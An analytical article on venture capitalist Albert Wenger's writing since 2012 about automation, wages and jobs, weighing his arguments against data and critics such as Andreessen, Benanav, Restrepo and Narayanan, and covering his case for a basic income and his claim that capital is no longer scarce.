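# Albert Wenger's early writing on machine learning, automation and jobs

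## How Wenger came to think that technology was weakening wages

Albert Wenger is a New York venture capitalist who has written for many years about how digital technology affects work and income. He studied economics and computer science at Harvard and earned a doctorate in information technology at MIT, according to *Albert Wenger*, his biography on the website of Union Square Ventures, where he is now a partner. In New America's *Shift Commission Candid Conversations* (2016), he recalled that his thesis advisor was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies how computers affect productivity and jobs. Wenger was president of del.icio.us, a service for saving and sharing web bookmarks, until Yahoo bought it, and he invested his own money in Etsy and Tumblr when they were young companies. Union Square Ventures, which invests in technology startups, then made him a venture partner. He had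 already been filling that role for some time, according to the firm's *Introducing Albert Wenger*. He set out his early thinking on automation mostly on his blog, Continuations, and later in a book, *The World After Capital*.

Wenger's first sustained posts on jobs date from the autumn of 2012. US unemployment had peaked at 10% three years earlier, after the financial crisis, and was still near 8%. Wenger came to think that the problem predated the crisis, while much of the political debate treated it as a temporary after-effect. He thought it showed up in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. If a country earns $100 and workers receive $60 of it in pay and benefits, the labor share is 60%. It can fall while pay is rising if profits, rents and interest rise faster.

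### Wages, spending and debt

Wenger made the argument in *Technology, Consumer Debt and the Labor Market*, a Continuations post from September 2012. (The date comes from his postscript, which mentions that Apple had announced the iPhone 5 the day before.) He wrote that he had been struggling to say why the economy worried him so much, and that a dinner conversation had given him "a kind of Eureka moment".

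Wenger begins with how the economy grew when consumer debt was not driving it. For decades, at least since the Second World War, companies made the new things consumers wanted and paid the wages consumers used to buy them. More production raised incomes, which led to more buying. In later writing he calls this cycle the job loop.

He then argues that technology raised productivity, the amount that an hour of work produces, so far that companies needed to pay less to labor. More goods came to market, but wages no longer rose with them, so people could not afford the extra goods. Hardly anyone noticed, because a housing bubble let households borrow the difference for perhaps two decades. Once families started paying down their loans, the gap became visible, and the economy created fewer jobs than in any earlier recovery from a recession. On this account, hiring would not return when households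 had cleared their debts, because only the debt had made the earlier growth possible.

In an invented economy, 100 bakers each earn $10 a week and together bake 100 loaves, which sell for $10 each. The bakers spend all $1,000 of their weekly wages on bread, so every loaf sells. Better ovens then let 90 bakers bake 120 loaves. At the old price the loaves are worth $1,200, but wages total only $900, enough for 90 loaves. If wage earners borrow $300 a week, they can buy all 120, and on paper the economy has grown by a fifth. After ten weeks they owe $3,000. When the lending stops, sales fall to 90 loaves, and layoffs begin because 68 bakers can produce that many.

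The example also shows that the argument is incomplete. The missing $300 is the bakery owners' income. If they spend it on bread, or pay builders to put up a second bakery, no gap opens. Prices may also fall. At $7.50 a loaf, $900 buys all 120 loaves, and everyone still in work is better off than before. Wenger's argument therefore needs three assumptions that he does not state: owners save much of what they gain, prices do not fall enough to compensate, and the savings are lent to wage earners instead of being invested in new production. Something like this may well have happened in the United States before 2008, but it depends on who saves and who borrows, and rising productivity alone does not cause it. Productivity also grew fast in the postwar decades, which Wenger treats as the healthy case.

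Wenger acknowledged that he had offered little evidence. He wrote that he was traveling in London and short of time, and he asked readers for links to data. For the larger claim that technology was rapidly displacing labor, he referred them to *Race Against the Machine*, a book by his old advisor Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. He predicted that if his explanation was correct, employment was "going to continue deteriorating".

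### "Thinking About Employment"

If productivity had grown for generations without breaking the cycle, something else must have changed. A few weeks later, in a series called "Thinking About Employment", Wenger argued that new kinds of work had previously absorbed the people machines displaced, but that no new source of jobs was now in sight.

In Part 1, Wenger charted the huge losses of farm and factory jobs over roughly two centuries and noted that total employment had risen in that time from 32% to about 45% of the population. *Employment Sectors* (2012), a response on another blog dated 29 October, summarizes Part 1 and places it a few days earlier. Official figures support both points. Agriculture's share of US employment fell from 3.4% in 1980 to 1.6% in 2011, according to The Editor's Desk's *Sector employment shifts around the world* (2012). In 1919, the Bureau of Labor Statistics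 counted 10.7 million manufacturing jobs among 27.1 million on nonfarm payrolls, or about two in five. By the end of 2015, payrolls had grown to 143.1 million. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, put manufacturing at 11.7 million jobs in May 2012, hardly more than in 1919. The commentary used the same history to argue against the pessimists, saying that cash machines and online shops were replacing tellers and shopkeepers as combine harvesters had replaced farm hands, yet total employment had held up.

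Wenger's case therefore rested on services, where nearly all the growth had been. In part 2, posted to Continuations the following week, he broke down service employment by category over the previous ten years. Most categories were flat or shrinking while the population grew by almost 10%. The exceptions were education and health, professional and business services, and leisure and hospitality, but pay looked weak even in those. Leisure and hospitality paid little above the minimum wage, and wage growth had started to level off in professional services in 2009 and in education and health in 2011.

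He then listed the ways in which productivity eats into service work (he announced five and gave six):

- A task disappears, as filing does when there is no more paper.
- A machine replaces the worker outright, as the cash machine replaces the teller.
- A tool lets one person do more, as diagnostic software does for a car mechanic.
- The customer takes the work over, as people do when they book their own flights.
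- The work moves abroad.
- A digital product reaches everyone at almost no extra cost, so that one sports writer online can serve readers for whom every regional newspaper once employed its own.

Wenger thought most of this was only beginning, and cited self-driving trucks in open-pit mines and software that reads documents for lawyers. He concluded that it would be foolish to count on services to fill the gap. He was optimistic about technology in the long run, but objected to people who were naive about the dislocation on the way. The mechanisms are plausible, but the wage data are much weaker support, because the ten years he looked at ended in the worst slump since the 1930s. With so many people looking for work, pay would have flattened with or without new machines.

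In *Thinking About Employment (Part 3)* he connected all this to inequality, and here the difference between median and average income matters. Take five households with incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. The average is $60,000, and so is the median, the income of the household in the middle. If the richest household's income doubles, the average rises to $80,000 and the median stays where it was. Wenger reproduced a chart in which average US household income kept pace with economic growth while the median fell behind from around 1980. He inferred that incomes at the top had been rising while those in the middle and below had stagnated or declined. (He called this the only way in which an average can outrun a median. Strictly it is not, since gains at the bottom can also lift the average without moving the middle, but nobody thinks that is what happened.)

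He paired that chart with one from two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which shows the labor share declining. Automation and globalization, he argued, both make capital more important relative to labor, and this widens inequality in two ways. First, a small part of the population owns most of the capital. Second, pay rises for people whose work complements capital, such as investors and chief executives, especially where automation lets one firm take most of a market. He thought education would not be enough of a remedy, because median wages had stagnated even as output per person and the shares of Americans with high school and college degrees grew. "Pressure on labor will only rise from here on out," he wrote. He left his own remedies to a fourth part.

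### The taxi driver's pay

Wenger's 2012 posts are mostly about jobs that disappear. In a later post on Continuations, he gave an example of technology lowering pay without eliminating the job. He wrote it on May Day, apparently in 2017, since it mentions Brexit and Trump's election. Driving a cab used to be decent work because it took local knowledge as well as the ability to drive. Navigation systems made that knowledge unnecessary, so existing drivers had to compete with anyone who could drive, and many earned less. A few well-paid jobs appeared at the companies that build navigation systems. Wenger saw the same split in retail and banking, and argued that the effects of automation are visible before jobs are fully automated.

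This argument is better than the one about debt because it assumes nothing about saving or borrowing, only that a skill loses its market value when a cheap device supplies it. It also means that the number of drivers can rise while their earnings fall, in which case counting jobs would not reveal the harm. But it is an incomplete account of what happened. At about the same time, ride-hailing companies in many cities were getting around the licenses that had limited the number of cabs, which would have brought in new drivers even if everyone had still been using paper maps.

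### The record since 2012

The latest job figures below come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official releases. The income figure is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The latest labor share is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Its earlier range is from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

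| Measure | When Wenger wrote | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 7.8% (September 2012) | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Share of the adult population in work | 58.7% (September 2012) | 59.3% (November 2026) |
| Median household income, in 2025 prices | roughly $70,000 (2012) | $87,460 (2025) |
| Labor share of nonfarm business income | mostly 54% to 57% since 2010 | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |

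Wenger's forecast about jobs was wrong. Unemployment was already falling when he wrote, and apart from the pandemic it kept falling for years, to 3.5% in late 2019. The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work also rose, from about 76% in 2012 to nearly 81% in 2024. The current unemployment rate may make the economy look stronger than it is. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month and that the labor force lost a million people in a year, and the share of all adults in work is barely higher than in 2012. But much of that reflects an aging population. Rainey quotes one economist who thinks hiring has stalled because few idle people are left to hire, which is close to the opposite of what Wenger feared.

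Because the forecast was conditional, its failure counts against the explanation behind it. The fall in household debt, from a little over 80% of GDP in 2012 to around 70% in 2024, also counts against it. If borrowing had been all that hid a broken cycle, employment should have suffered as borrowing shrank relative to the economy. Wenger could reply that part 2 covered government debt as well as consumer debt, and that federal debt grew a great deal over the same years. That reply would preserve the idea of a hidden gap but make it very hard to refute.

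Middle incomes also did better than he expected. The 2025 median is the highest since the series began in 1967, according to *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026), and the official poverty rate is 10.2%, down from 15% in 2012. But nearly all the growth in the median happened before the pandemic, and CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* reports a rise of only 2.5% since 2019. Contreras (2026), in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*, adds that lower earners fell behind as the median reached its latest record. According to Rainey's figures, hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7%. Low unemployment therefore coincided with falling real pay, as in the taxi example, though a single year of high inflation could also produce this combination.

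Wenger's account has held up best on the labor share, but the timing of the share's fall doesn't match it well. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, by Phillips's figures, and was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). By 2010 it had dropped into the range shown in the table, and it mostly stayed there for about fifteen years before the recent lows. Most of the fall therefore came in the decade before he wrote, and "pressure on labor will only rise" describes the years just after 2012 rather poorly. The fall since 2000 also doesn't fit neatly with a break two decades before 2012, or with the split between average and median incomes around 1980.

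It fits globalization better. US manufacturing employment held up fairly well until about 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. By 2015 American factories had lost more than five million jobs. In the postscript about the iPhone 5, Wenger observed that Apple would make billions from US sales and pay very little of it in US wages. In the series he ranked globalization beside automation as a cause, but he never tried to say how much each contributed. Market power is another possible cause, since firms with few rivals can raise prices further above their costs, which increases profits at the expense of pay even without new machines.

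The most direct challenge to Wenger's view is Aaron Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work*. Benanav agrees that demand for labor has been persistently low but denies that technology is the reason. He argues that economic growth has slowed since the 1970s because industrial overcapacity spread around the world and nothing replaced industry as an engine of growth, and that slower growth creates fewer jobs. Productivity figures are one way to choose between the two accounts. If machines were displacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should have been rising unusually fast too, but from 2007 to 2019 it grew at roughly half its postwar pace. When the New America interviewer raised a version of this puzzle in 2016, Wenger answered that economists needed better ways to measure the value people get from free services, and mentioned that Brynjolfsson was working on one. This answer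 has some merit, since a free service can drive paid competitors out of business. But Wenger's 2012 argument was about companies that sell more while paying less for labor, and those gains should appear in the ordinary statistics.

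## Must new work replace the work that machines take over?

Wenger's gloomy forecasts of 2012 depended on the claim that there might no longer be enough new work for the people machines displace. The usual reply is that people have said this since the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and that new work has appeared every time. In 2014 Wenger publicly debated the question with Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and one of the best-known optimists in technology.

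### Andreessen's case

In June 2014 Andreessen wrote in the title of a blog post that he did not believe robots would eat all the jobs. In a passage quoted by mathbabe (2014) in *Marc Andreessen and Al3x Payne*, he wrote that the smartphone had put the means of production within everyone's grasp.

Andreessen (2014) set out the reasoning in tweets that the magazine Policy Options reprinted that November. He wrote that the fear of robots is Luddism and rests on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work. He countered it with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that human wants are infinite, so there is always more to do, and wrote that "200 years of history confirms" it. He concluded that anyone who thinks this time is different must believe either that people will stop having new wants or that most people will be unable to adapt to the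 new fields that serve those wants. Andreessen rejected both ideas. He expected almost everyone to have a connected device by 2020, and found it hard to believe that people would do nothing useful with one.

Andreessen acknowledged that displacement hurts people and called it "a serious issue that must be addressed". He wanted better access to education, markets that let workers and capital move quickly, and "a vigorous social safety net", which growth would pay for. But he thought slowing technology down to protect jobs would punish consumers. When an economist friend objected that most people are like horses, with only manual labor to offer, Andreessen answered that he didn't believe it and didn't want to live in a world where it was true. The second part of his answer is a hope and has no bearing on whether the friend was right.

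### "What is different now?"

On August 3, 2014, Andreessen tweeted a link to an old manifesto about technology taking all the jobs and asked his followers to guess who wrote it and when. Wenger replied on Continuations with *It Is OK to Worry about Work*, which another blog reposted on August 5 as *VC Bigshot Wenger (Union Square) Says VC Bigshot Andreesen Is Wrong* (2014). Wenger's reply refers to 1964, so the manifesto was probably *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum on automation that academics and activists sent to President Johnson that year.

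Wenger argued that a forecast that has failed before can come true when the conditions behind the failure change. He drew on their shared profession, venture investing. Investors constantly meet startups trying something that has failed before. A lazy investor dismisses them, while Union Square Ventures asks "what is different now?" Apple's Newton, a handheld computer of the 1990s, flopped, but the iPhone succeeded once chips were faster and cellular networks were in place. Electric cars failed repeatedly until batteries got cheaper. Wenger also borrowed the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that is fed regularly for months, concludes that the farmer means well, and believes this until Thanksgiving.

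Wenger thought computing was the condition that had changed. The machines of the first industrial revolution supplied muscle, and people kept their jobs because they supplied the brain power. Machines were now beginning to supply brain power as well.

Wenger's argument is enough to reopen the question, which is all he said he was doing, but it does little to answer it. His startup examples are all ideas that eventually worked, and many ideas fail every time someone tries them. He also overstated the contrast between muscle and brain. By 2014 computers had been taking over mental work for half a century, from bookkeeping to typesetting, without causing mass unemployment. The contrast becomes serious only if machines can do mental work in general, so that a displaced bookkeeper finds them already doing the work in the next occupation too. Andreessen thought they could not. According to Hon,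 he believed that nobody knew how to automate creativity, art, science or caring for others. AI systems now compose music and illustrate books, so the work on that list looks less safe from automation than it did.

### The years in between

Wenger said he shared Andreessen's faith in human creativity, but that it did not settle the matter because people may need a long time to find the new work. An employer can fire people in a day, but learning a new skill takes years, and somebody has to create the new job first. Wenger developed this point in *Lump of Labor*, on Continuations. It probably dates from late 2014, because it mentions a recent interview with Andreessen, perhaps *In Conversation* (Roose 2014), published on October 20.

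Suppose automation eliminates 10,000 jobs at once and a new industry then hires 2,000 of those people at the end of each year. After five years everyone is working again and the number of jobs has recovered, but the group has lost 30,000 years of work (10,000 in the first year, 8,000 in the second, and so on). If a new wave of the same size arrives every year and hiring stays at 2,000, the number of people out of work keeps growing, even though new jobs keep appearing as Andreessen said they would.

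During industrialization, Wenger wrote, farm work disappeared faster than factory work grew, and the surplus of labor let factory owners pay a pittance for long hours in horrible conditions. He blamed the resulting upheaval for the European revolutions of 1848 and, in large part, for both World Wars. When he was writing, more than two thousand Europeans had joined the Islamic State, and he thought one key reason was youth unemployment above 20%.

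The economic part of Wenger's argument is sound, since British real wages lagged far behind output per worker for decades in the early nineteenth century. The political part is much weaker. Failed harvests and demands for constitutions also drove the revolutions of 1848, few historians would trace the First World War mainly to displaced farm hands, and Europe's youth unemployment in 2014 owed more to the euro crisis than to automation. Still, Andreessen had already conceded the main point. Both men expected painful displacement and wanted help for the people affected, but they disagreed about how bad it would be and whether new jobs were certain to come eventually.

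### Two conditions for paid work

On that last question *Lump of Labor* is more careful than anything Wenger had written before. People used to move from farms to factories and from factories to services. Next, he wrote, they will move from services to some activity X. He agreed that people will never run out of ideas for X, but being busy with X is different from making a living at it. People now pay to sail boats and ride horses, which others once did for wages. X supports workers only if

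- enough people are willing and able to pay for it, and
- human labor is cheaper than machine labor at producing it.

Andreessen's choice between "no new wants" and "people can't adapt" omits two other reasons new jobs might not appear. Even if people have new wants and others learn to serve them, the customers may have no money, or a machine may do the work for less.

Wenger applied the first condition to his own candidates. Elder care looks promising because the number of old people is growing, but many of them have no retirement savings, so the money has to come from their children, insurers or the state. Elder care does well on the second condition for now, because lifting and washing a frail person in an ordinary home is hard for a robot, and many patients want a human to do it.

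Music has the opposite problem, with enormous demand but also enormous supply. Wenger noted that people were uploading 100 hours of video to YouTube every minute. With that much on offer, the price can fall to zero. Music now also does badly on the second condition, because software generates passable songs for almost nothing. Live performance is the exception, since the audience is paying to see a person play.

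Almost everyone would like a cleaner environment, but hardly anyone can buy one, because a person who pays to remove carbon from the air shares the benefit with the whole world. Wenger proposed creating the missing market by putting a price on carbon, so that people would be paid to plant forests and install solar panels. Such legislation would meet the first condition but do nothing for the second, because if machines learn to plant trees cheaply, the money will be spent on machines instead of workers.

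He thought that a basic income would make both conditions more likely to hold, but insisted that economic theory cannot determine whether they will. One can only appeal to history. Optimists cite two industrial revolutions, but the decline of the horse is a precedent for the opposite outcome. According to figures from the journalist Annie Lowrey, reproduced in DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026), farms in the United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 700,000 a century later.

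### The objection from comparative advantage

Economists address the second condition with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. It holds that a worker can still have work without being better than a machine at anything, as long as machine time is scarce and has other uses. A reader made this argument against Wenger in the comments on Continuations, saying that AI will always use costly resources and so will always leave a place for human labor.

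Take an invented economy with two services, contracts and lessons:

| | Contracts per hour | Lessons per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 100 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 1 |

The server is better at both. If contracts sell for 50 cents each, a server earns $50 an hour by drafting them. Its owner will use it to teach only if the ten lessons it can give in an hour also bring in $50, or $5 each. A person who charges slightly less than $5 for a lesson therefore gets the work. This is also efficient, because each lesson she gives frees six minutes of server time, enough to draft ten contracts, while she could have drafted only one in the hour the lesson takes her.

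So she has a job, but she can't earn more than $5 an hour, because her pupils would switch to the server if she charged more. She makes $40 in an eight-hour day, so she can't live on her wages if food and rent cost $60 a day. If more servers push the price of a contract down to 10 cents, a server earns $10 an hour and the most she can charge for a lesson falls to $1. If someone instead finds a use for servers worth $500 an hour, she can charge up to $50. Whether she can live on her wages depends on how scarce computing remains and on whether the things she needs get cheaper too.

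The economist Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). When he reposted it on Noahpinion two years later, he complained that readers thought he had promised good jobs for everyone, when he had said only that such a future is possible. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, returns to the example of horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers. It argues that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage is compatible with mass displacement and collapsing wages.

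In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his mathematical model of the long run, computers then take over every task that growth depends on. People may go on working, but no one can earn more than the value of the computing needed to replace them, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

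Yet Restrepo also finds that average wages end up higher than they were before such machines existed. Workers' share of the economy shrinks toward zero, but the economy grows vastly larger. The result requires competitive markets, and it concerns the average, so people whose skills take little computing to copy could still do badly. But it means a collapse in the labor share, which worried Wenger in 2012, need not make workers poorer in absolute terms.

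Wenger wrote that nothing in economics requires human labor to be cheaper than machine labor. Comparative advantage shows that he was wrong on this point, because as long as machines are scarce, human labor will be cheaper at something if wages are low enough. But the principle doesn't determine whether people would be "paid enough", which was his worry.

### The replicator

About a decade later, Wenger saw the lump of labor argument become popular again in discussions of AI, and he answered it in *The Magic Employment Fallacy*, on Continuations. The post is undated but probably dates from 2025, because Continuations lists it a little before his post on the Jevons paradox, where a reader mentions Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay deal. By then he had gone beyond defending the right to worry. *Will AI Really Take Our Jobs?*, a Big Technology Podcast episode from 2024 or earlier, advertises him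 as arguing that AI job losses will definitely happen.

The magic employment fallacy is the belief that growth must always create enough new work to replace the work that automation removes. Wenger argues against it using the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes anything without human help. In his example, people think up wild new things to make, so demand for replicators soars and the economy booms, but nobody gets hired because replicators build the additional replicators.

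In 2014, Wenger wrote that the lump of labor idea is a fallacy only if his two conditions hold. This confuses two claims, because the amount of work in an economy can change, making the lump of labor idea false, even while the amount left for people shrinks. His later post improves on this by recognizing that an economy can grow without limit and still need fewer workers.

The thought experiment also counters the argument from comparative advantage, though Wenger doesn't say so. The teacher had a job because server time was scarce. If replicators make more replicators at no cost, machine time is never scarce and she has nothing to offer. But real machines need energy, land and raw materials, so the thought experiment shows only that growth without jobs is conceivable. Wenger and Andreessen disagree about how close the world will come to that.

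Wenger leaves out much of his 2014 argument. He no longer asks who will pay for the new activities, and the replicator example makes that question easy to overlook because nobody in *Star Trek* seems to need money. He reduces the mismatch between fast firing and slow retraining to a remark that getting to such a world is "the real challenge".

Wenger did become more hopeful about work that customers value because a person does it. In 2014 he thought the list of such jobs "isn't super long". Now he calls them "human qua human" jobs, a term he credits to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, and can imagine "a beautiful world" in which people prize handmade goods and personal service. These jobs meet the second condition by definition, but their number depends on the first, which is how many customers have money to spend on them. Wenger doesn't estimate that number. His later computer model of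 an advanced AI economy leaves this sector out, as he acknowledged in *Modeling The AGI Economy*, on Continuations.

### Coal, food and the Jevons paradox

In his next post on the subject, Wenger thought the optimists had a new favorite argument. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as engines burned coal more efficiently, Britain used more coal, because products became cheaper and people bought many more of them. The optimists argue that AI might similarly increase the number of jobs, with each product taking less work but people buying so many more products that more workers are needed.

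Wenger writes on his blog, Continuations, that total labor equals the number of units produced times the labor in each unit. If AI saves 90% of the labor per unit, output has to grow tenfold to keep employment level. That is impossible for food, because people can only eat so much, and farm employment fell as machines improved. Prices also have to drop for demand to grow, but a monopolist can keep them high and take the savings as profit. And if wages fall across the whole economy, customers have less to spend.

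The hurdle is even higher than he suggests. Suppose labor is half the cost of a product. Saving 90% of it lowers the price by 45%, even if competition makes companies pass on the full saving and the AI costs nothing. Customers would then have to buy ten times as much in response to a 45% discount. His reader objected that tenfold growth is quite plausible in many industries, such as law, where most disputes never reach a court because litigation is too expensive. That may be right for law, but then the paradox has to be argued industry by industry and can't be used as a general reassurance.

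Wenger adds that Jevons was wrong about coal's future because he overlooked substitutes such as oil. He argues that people likewise overlook possible sources of purpose other than work. A more obvious lesson is that efficiency raises demand for a resource only while nothing replaces it. Lowrey, whom DeLong quotes, asks whether workers are like coal or like a horse, meaning whether efficiency will raise demand for them or machines will replace them.

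### The evidence so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 paper by Wenger's thesis advisor, Erik Brynjolfsson, and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with those in which it can do few.

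Within the same firm, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the less exposed ones, according to the summary in *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025). Because this decline is relative, if a firm's less exposed entry-level jobs grew by 10%, the exposed ones fell by only about 4%. The gap opened after large language models spread, and there was no statistically significant effect for older workers. The gap appeared where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

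The pattern remained when the researchers excluded the technology sector, which suggests that it wasn't just the result of technology firms hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping. It also remained when they excluded jobs that people can do from home. Comparing jobs within a firm also rules out problems that affected all of its staff equally. But Chandar says the study is observational, since nobody assigned AI to firms at random. Two later studies, one of US firms and one of the UK, also found declines in entry-level jobs. A Danish study found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not.

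Chandar judges AI's effect on the workforce as a whole "likely small right now". Four studies using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, found at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs, and the Danish researchers found little overall effect through 2024. These findings are compatible with the result for young workers, who are a small part of the workforce. Together they look more like the start of Wenger's painful transition than like an economy without work. The studies stop in 2025, however, and AI has improved a great deal since.

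Andreessen remains confident in *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (2026), where he points to declining population growth and predicts that the remaining human workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more detailed case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. AI speeds up the coding, but coding was only about a third of the work. By Wenger's formula, even if AI did all the coding for free, demand would have to grow by only 50% to keep every engineer employed. Narayanan also thinks the other two parts are growing.

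He adds that demand has often grown much faster than that. Each generation of programming tools made engineers roughly ten times as productive, and employment in software grew by a factor of about 10,000. There are more radiologists now than when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted their extinction, and the number of translators is roughly stable even though machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Narayanan also expects change to be slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the whole building around it. AI agents are still unreliable. Over about two years of new models, their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

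If Narayanan is right about the pace, the transition argument is much weaker, since people would have decades to retrain. But his examples cover the number of jobs and not pay, so they would not show the loss to a translator who now corrects machine output at half the old rate, just as a count of taxi drivers would not have shown their falling earnings. He also says the forecast holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. Even then he expects people to stay in charge, partly because he thinks they should refuse to let AI run companies. Some human work would then survive because voters and lawmakers insisted on it, even if a machine could do it for less.

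## Capital, attention and the case for a basic income

Wenger's first answer to the shortage of work he feared was to create more of it. He set this out in *Thinking About Employment (Part 4)*, on Continuations, probably in late 2012, since he mentions the "fiscal cliff", a budget deadline Washington faced that winter. He doubted the usual remedies. Unions struggle to organize workers when many people have no job, and a higher minimum wage, which he could support for a while, would eventually give employers more reason to buy machines. He made three proposals of his own:

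- support for online marketplaces, such as Etsy, Airbnb and TaskRabbit, where individuals sell goods or services
- taxes on carbon and on unhealthy food ingredients, with prizes for medical innovation and space exploration
- redistribution through the tax system, and health insurance that does not depend on having a job

The taxes would shift spending toward industries that need more workers, and redistribution would help people who earned too little on the marketplaces. Wenger's firm had invested in several of these marketplaces, so he had an interest in their success. He also overestimated how long some of the work would last. His list included the ride-hailing service Sidecar, and about two years later he told an audience that self-driving cars would replace drivers.

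By then he had turned to a basic income. He first proposed it at a conference in Detroit, according to Continuations' *TEDxNewYork*, and then expanded on it in a TEDx talk. Coelho (2015) posted the video in January 2015 in *Albert Wenger, "A BIG idea, a bot idea"*. In the transcript, Continuations' *BIG and BOT Policy Proposals*, he suggests that the government pay everyone over about 16 enough for food, clothing and shelter. People would get the money first and choose their work afterwards. He wanted to start with an experiment on a thousand people in Detroit. His partner Fred Wilson wrote in AVC's *Video Of The Week* (2015) that years of hearing these ideas had moved him from "dismissive, to skeptical, to supportive of experimenting".

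Wenger's goal changed along with his policy proposals. In 2012 he wanted the economy to use more labor. In a 2018 book draft on Continuations, he wrote that "we should prefer automation over human employment", and he credited unions with making labor expensive enough that companies had to invent better machines.

### Scarce, sufficient and abundant

Wenger came to prefer automation because he thinks the world now has enough capital and is short of attention. He argues that foragers were short of food, farming societies of land, and industrial societies of capital, though he admits that historians will object to such a tidy sequence. He made the argument in a post called "Land, Capital, Attention: This Time it Is the Same" and developed it in *The World After Capital*. A draft of the book was public by May 2016, when MetaFilter's *WORLD OF TOMORROW* (2016) linked to it.

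Economists call something scarce when getting more of it means giving up something else, and a price is the usual sign of this. Wenger used roughly this definition in his TEDx talk. He replaced it in a 2018 draft of *World After Capital* on Continuations, arguing that ownership can put a price on anything. If a company owned the atmosphere and charged people to breathe, air would become scarce in the economists' sense, even though there was as much of it as before. Wenger instead calls a thing scarce only when there is less of it than people need, sufficient when there is enough, and abundant when meeting everyone's needs costs nothing extra.

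In a town with 1,000 households and 1,050 homes that rent for $1,500 a month, homes are scarce to an economist because anyone who wants a second one has to pay for it. Wenger would call them sufficient, even if landlords left 100 homes empty and 50 families slept in their cars, because the town would have enough homes but distribute them badly.

He isn't consistent about this. In *Scarcity*, a chapter of World After Capital, he counts food as scarce if people starve because not enough "has been produced (or made available)". By that wording, housing would count as scarce because of the 50 families, and capital would count as scarce because of poor countries. His argument depends on the stricter reading and on an agreed list of needs, which he concedes in the book's *Needs* chapter is hard to draw up.

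### Is there enough capital?

Wenger first argued that capital was no longer in short supply. In *Capital Is No Longer Scarce*, published on Continuations no later than 2018, he put the world's investable capital at over $100 trillion and estimated that firms and households needed about $46 trillion to pay their bills while waiting for income. He also cited low interest rates, which have since risen, and the extraordinary sums that Uber had raised. The comparison is poor because the $46 trillion excludes the machines and buildings that companies also have to finance.

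In World After Capital, Wenger switched to physical capital, meaning the machines and buildings themselves. He gives the example of a Spanish galleon full of gold in a storm, whose sailors need a stronger boat or a better knowledge of the weather. He then goes through human needs one by one to argue that capital is no longer scarce. A Japanese indoor farm, for example, can grow 30,000 heads of lettuce a day, and 60 hours of American labor paid for about 10 hours of light in 1800 but over 100,000 hours in 1990. He makes an exception for climate change, which could make capital scarce again for supplying water to Mexico City or cooling homes in India.

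The journalist Bethany McLean and the economist Luigi Zingales interviewed Wenger about the book on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* (2022). Afterwards, Zingales doubted that there was enough physical capital to give everyone long-lasting healthcare. McLean objected that physical capital comes from financial capital, so whoever controls the money decides what gets built and for whom. In the book, Wenger accepts that physical capital comes from financial capital.

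His examples mostly show how fast people can build things, not that they have already built enough. Roughly two billion people still lack safely managed drinking water, and many of them need pipes and treatment plants that do not exist. He can defend the weaker claim that the world could build enough to meet everyone's basic needs without causing shortages elsewhere. That would still be remarkable, and it is probably true of food, clothing and simple shelter.

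The claim about attention has a different problem, which is that Wenger calls capital sufficient even though it is badly distributed, but calls attention scarce because it is badly directed. Nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, and he thinks people spend too few of them on their purpose in life and on dangers such as climate change and pandemics. But by his own figures, in World After Capital's *Trapped*, Americans spend about ten and a half hours a day consuming media, so they have plenty of attention to redirect. He could make his point better without the word "scarce" by saying that money and machines do nothing about a problem until somebody decides to work on it.

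### The data center boom

The AI data center boom of 2026 looks like a counterexample. Companies are competing for money, chips and electricity on a far larger scale than Uber's fundraising. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $27 billion venture to develop a single campus in Louisiana. Capital is plainly scarce in the economists' sense, since investors charge for it and a dollar spent on servers can't also be spent on a hospital.

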